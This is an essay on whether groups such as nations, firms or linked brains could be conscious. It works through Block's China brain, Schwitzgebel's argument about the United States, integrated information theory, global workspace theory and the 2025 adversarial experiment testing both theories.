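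A stronger objection is that intuition is a poor guide to unfamiliar systems. Block admits that a brain does not seem like the kind of thing that could have feelings either. He replies that we know from our own case that brains do have them, so we can reject that intuition, but we have no such reason to reject it for the nation. But if intuition is wrong about brains, the one case we can check, it should not count for much in other cases.

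Block's method would also need more people than anyone can picture, so we can't trust our intuitions about what such a crowd would feel. *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987) reports Paul and Patricia Churchland's calculation that it would take at least 10^30,000,000 people. A number this large arises if each person handles one combination of inputs, because 100 million light-sensitive cells that are either on or off have 2^100,000,000 combinations. The objection doesn't apply to the more familiar version of the story, in which each person imitates one neuron, because that would take only 86 billion people.

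People's intuitions also vary. List cites a study by Knobe and Prinz in which people were much less willing to say that groups have feelings than that they have intentions, and another in which this reluctance depended partly on culture.

In *the planetary egregore passes you*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel uses what he calls the *argument from equivalence* to draw the opposite lesson from cases like Block's. Neurons transmit information efficiently, but ants and people can transmit it too, and he writes, "There's nothing supernatural about neurons". He argues that anyone who finds it ridiculous that an ant colony's scent trails could produce consciousness has to explain why cells passing molecules to each other could.

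Hoel's argument makes it hard to deny that a group is conscious just because of what it is made of. But the argument depends on the group's parts doing work equivalent to that of neurons, which ants may not do. The citizens in Block's thought experiment do this work for an hour by following instructions copied from a brain, as people would if they simulated a brain by hand. Even if the nation were conscious for that hour, it would not follow that a nation going about its ordinary business is conscious.

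### Is the United States conscious?

The most detailed argument that an existing group is conscious comes from Schwitzgebel (2015), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*. *Materialism* here is the view that you are conscious because the matter you are made of is organised in the right way. The argument runs as follows:

1. Rabbits are conscious, because their brains are a lot like ours.
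2. Aliens that talked and behaved much as we do would be conscious too, even if their bodies worked very differently.
3. Some of those aliens could have scattered parts, or consist of many smaller creatures. A group can therefore be conscious.
4. A rabbit is not very clever, so a conscious group need not be clever either.
5. The United States has the features that materialists usually think make brains conscious.
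6. So if materialism is true, the United States probably has a stream of experience of its own, besides those of its citizens.

To support the third step, Schwitzgebel imagines two species. The supersquids of Sirius keep most of their brain in a thousand detachable limbs. The limbs exchange light signals so fast that a squid can send them hunting across the sea and still think as one animal. The antheads of Antares look like woolly mammoths, discuss Shakespeare and hold political office on Earth, though they think ten times more slowly than humans. Their heads contain ten million insects instead of neurons, and no single insect knows anything about Shakespeare. Schwitzgebel thinks that if we met antheads, we would regard them as conscious, and that we should still do so after learning about the insects.

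For the fifth step, he points out that the United States pursues goals, responds to threats and monitors itself. Its army goes around mountains instead of crashing into them, and its Census Bureau counts its people. He also compares the quantity of information in a brain and in the country. A brain has about 10^11 neurons with about 1,000 connections each, or 10^14 in total. The country has about 3 × 10^8 people, and each of their eyes has about 10^8 light-sensitive cells. If one three-hundredth of what those cells detect counts as information from other people, that is also 10^14 connections.

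This comparison is generous to the country, because people take in far more information than they send out. At Zheng and Meister's 10 bits per second each, 300 million people produce 3 billion bits per second. If each neuron sends one bit per second, a human brain produces nearly 30 times as much. But Schwitzgebel's argument needs the country to match only a small mammal. A mouse, with fewer than 100 million neurons by his figure, would produce less than 100 million bits per second. The country exceeds that even on this stricter count. The harder question is whether its parts are connected in the right way.

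### Speed, connections and conscious parts

The philosopher Andy Clark argued that consciousness depends on large numbers of neurons acting in precise synchrony, which people exchanging words do not achieve. Schwitzgebel replies by imagining planet-sized aliens whose signals take hours to arrive. If they behaved as we do, only much more slowly, he sees no principled reason to deny them experience. His reply is close to Block's about time-lapse films, although the two disagree about nearly everything else in the argument.

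David Chalmers suggested, without endorsing it, the objection that the United States may owe its abilities mostly to what happens inside its citizens and only slightly to how they are connected. Similarly, a mammoth steered by two people who sit in its hump and talk to each other might seem clever, but nearly all its cleverness would belong to the two people. Schwitzgebel answers that parts of a rabbit's brain also do a lot of work before passing on the result, as when its visual system detects a snake, and that the country has 300 million parts in constant contact, not two.

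It would matter a great deal to this objection how much the connections contribute, and nobody has measured that for a country.

Fred Dretske objected that a country's representations depend on the intentions of other conscious beings, much as a column of mercury represents the temperature only because people use it that way. Schwitzgebel replies that citizens are parts of the country, whereas the people who read a thermometer are outside it. Daniel Dennett thought it unhelpful to call the country conscious, because readers would imagine something too much like a person. Schwitzgebel agrees that we should not assume a nation's anger feels like ours, but thinks we can avoid that mistake without denying that the nation feels anything.

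Others have proposed that no conscious being can have conscious parts. Hilary Putnam adopted such a rule for creatures that feel pain, to exclude swarms of bees, but gave no further argument for it. Block pointed out an odd consequence of such a rule. If tiny conscious creatures took over the work of your neurons without your noticing, you would stop being conscious, though you would still say you were.

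François Kammerer offers a different principle in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015). Schwitzgebel replies in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that this principle may not exclude actual groups, makes a group's experience depend on details inside its members that seem irrelevant, and seems designed to get the desired answer.

A materialist can also reject the earlier steps, for example by denying that rabbits are conscious or by insisting that consciousness requires neurons. Schwitzgebel thinks these options are at least as strange as a conscious country. He is unsure whether he has shown that the United States is conscious, challenged materialists to find a good criterion that excludes it, or given a reason to distrust general theories of consciousness.

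### How a quantity can decide who is conscious

*Integrated information theory*, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, supplies a criterion of this sort. It starts from features that its supporters believe every experience has. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) give the example of waking up in a bedroom. You experience the left and right sides of the room together, as a single whole. The experience also has definite limits, since it includes the scene in front of you but not the wall behind your head. They infer that the physical system responsible for an experience must also be a single whole with definite limits.

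The theory measures wholeness by *phi*, roughly how much a system's parts affect each other across its weakest division. List uses a simplified version by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson divides the system into two sides, fixes the state of one side, sets the other at random, and measures how uncertain the first side's next state becomes. He then does the same in the other direction and adds the two results. The weakest division is the one whose total is lowest relative to the number of parts on its smaller side, and phi is that division's total.

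Suppose 100 people sit in a circle, each holding up a black or white card, and each copies the left-hand neighbour's last card. Divide the circle into two arcs of 50. If the cards in one arc are random, only one person in the other arc has an uncertain next card, which is one bit. The other direction adds another bit, for a total of 2. No other division has a lower total relative to the size of its smaller side, so phi is 2. Two people who copy each other also have a phi of 2. The other 98 people do not make the group more integrated, because its two halves still affect each other at only two points.

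The *exclusion rule* then turns a difference in quantity into a difference in kind. Where several systems overlap, as a brain overlaps with the firm it belongs to, only the one with the highest phi is conscious. The others have no experience, however high their phi. *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (2026) explains that the current version of the theory uses a separate quantity, written with a capital letter, for how much consciousness the conscious system has.

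Suppose two people's brains each have a phi of 10, and an engineer gradually strengthens a link between them. For simplicity, assume each brain's own phi stays the same. When the phi of the linked pair reaches 9.9, there are still two conscious subjects. At 10.1 there is one, and neither brain has its own experience any more. Hoel, who worked on the theory but thinks it has several problems, compares this to a small soap bubble merging with a larger one, and calls the moment of merging a "pop".

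In this example, more of the same connection is enough to cross the boundary, so the theory supports the threshold view about experience. But it gives no reason to expect ability to jump at the same point. A pair at 10.1 might solve almost the same problems as a pair at 9.9.

### Why List doubts group experience

List argues that real groups probably have a very low phi. In most large organisations, departments affect each other much less than people within the same department do, so the organisation can be divided where the links are weak. If half of a company's directors started voting at random, the other half would adapt and carry on. Most of a group's information processing also takes place inside its members' heads. He expects a typical organisation's phi to be far lower than a mouse brain's.

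List also argues from the exclusion rule that even if a firm had a phi of 5, employees with a phi of 10 would prevent it from being conscious. He concludes that a company can bear responsibility for an oil spill without having the rights of a person, since it is probably not conscious and so cannot suffer.

List presents this as a tentative argument that depends on a controversial theory. Aaronson has described a system that would only perform mechanical calculations and yet have a very high phi. List can accept that this system is not conscious, because his argument requires only that high phi is necessary for a high degree of consciousness, not that it is sufficient. *What it might be like to be a group agent* objects that he dismisses groups too quickly, because a group could in principle be integrated enough, though its experience would probably be very unlike its members'. The mathematics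 also sets no obvious limit, since *Existence of an infinite family* concerns systems that obey every rule of the theory and have arbitrarily large amounts of integrated information, though this does not show that people could form such a system by talking.

Schwitzgebel attacks the exclusion rule itself. In his example, an election has so many connected ballot measures that one more postal vote could raise the electorate's phi above that of its voters. Every voter would then lose consciousness but go on talking and acting as before. This is strange, but Schwitzgebel also says that strangeness is a poor objection to a theory, so he can't rely on it heavily here. His other objection is harder to answer. Tononi defends the rule partly by arguing that we should not assume more conscious beings than necessary, but it is unclear why a group's consciousness should be unnecessary just because its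 members are conscious.

### How many subjects are in a split brain?

The same dispute arises about individual people. Sperry and Gazzaniga concluded that a split-brain patient has two streams of consciousness, whereas Pinto thinks there is still only one subject.

If each half of the brain has a higher phi than the whole, the exclusion rule implies that there are two subjects. Pinto estimates that perhaps one bit per second crosses between the halves. Since each half has an enormous number of internal connections, this estimate would then count against his own conclusion. But nobody has measured phi for a human brain or either half, and the deeper structures that still connect the halves may matter.

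The patients' reports cannot settle the question. They say they feel unchanged, but the left hemisphere usually controls speech, and it might produce the same report whether or not there was another subject in the right hemisphere.

One could also say that a split brain contains something between one subject and two. The halves might share an experience of where an object is, for example, but not of what it is. Albantakis and colleagues deny that such an in-between state makes sense. They argue that anyone who tries to imagine an experience that is not a whole ends up imagining two whole experiences. If they are right, reconnecting a split brain must at some point replace two subjects with one, whereas otherwise the change could be gradual.

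### Broadcasting instead of integration

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed *global workspace theory*, which explains consciousness without phi. In this theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work separately, and information becomes conscious when a shared exchange, the workspace, makes it available to all of them. Someone who notices a smell of smoke can talk about it, remember it and run from it because the systems for speech, memory and movement have all received the information.

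A hospital could broadcast information in a similar way if an alert about a patient's penicillin allergy reached the doctors, the pharmacy and the ward, and all of them adjusted what they did. If a nurse only records the allergy in a file that nobody else opens, the information stays with one processor. List accepts that the theory would in principle allow groups to be conscious. The theory has no exclusion rule, so the hospital and the nurse could both have experiences. Two linked brains might also share only some information, so the theory does not obviously imply a single moment at which two subjects become one.

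Following Chalmers, List worries that the theory explains awareness and then assumes that experience comes with it. For example, nothing about a hospital-wide alert explains why there should be anything it is like to be the hospital.

### The 2025 test of both theories

Supporters of the two theories agreed on a joint experiment and decided in advance which results would count against each. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment, in which 256 people saw pictures of faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Researchers who favoured neither theory recorded brain activity using three methods, including electrodes inside the skulls of 34 patients.

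Integrated information theorists expected areas at the back of the brain to stay active and synchronised for as long as a person saw a picture. Workspace theorists expected a brief burst of activity at the front when the picture appeared and another when it vanished. Researchers could tell faces from objects with more than 95 per cent accuracy using electrode recordings from the back of the brain, for about as long as the picture lasted, but the areas there did not stay synchronised. Recordings from the front allowed about 70 per cent accuracy for a fraction of a second. They contained hardly any information about which way a face was turned, and generally showed no burst when the picture vanished.

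The results therefore challenged both theories, and *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that the researchers declined to name a winner. The experiments also tested only where and when each theory predicts activity in a human brain. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that the central ideas, phi and the workspace, are difficult to test directly, and a supporter could keep either idea while changing the predicted location. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for further tests in monkeys and mice. Because groups have no front or back of the brain, the results so far barely change what either theory implies about them.

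### What could count as evidence

One promising measure of consciousness uses a magnetic pulse to stimulate the brain. In awake people, the pulse sets off a complicated pattern of activity across the cortex. In deep sleep or under anaesthesia, the response stays local or becomes uniform. Tononi and Christof Koch report that an index of this complexity has so far been high in every conscious person tested, and that it drops when people lose consciousness.

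An investigator could try something similar with a firm by planting news in one department and tracing its effects. But researchers could check the index in people by asking them, once awake, whether they had been conscious. Nobody has a comparable way to find out whether a firm with a high score feels anything.

Behaviour alone may not settle whether a collective is conscious, because the theories disagree about what behaviour shows. Block argues that if his nation's artificial body screamed, the best explanation would be that its designers had built it to imitate a person. When a government announces that the nation is grieving, the feelings of its officials and citizens are enough to explain the announcement. On integrated information theory, a system whose signals only pass forwards can have a phi of zero, however impressive its output. A functionalist would see a much stronger case for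 consciousness in a group that behaved like a person and had a similar internal organisation.

Linking two people's brains might provide better evidence, especially if the experimenters could switch the link off and ask both people what happened. We already have good reason to trust what people say about their experiences. But Hoel points out that people may be unable to tell which of their thoughts came from someone else, because everything in a person's stream of consciousness normally belongs to that person. If both people remembered tasting the same cup of coffee, one merged subject might have tasted it, or each might have tasted it separately.
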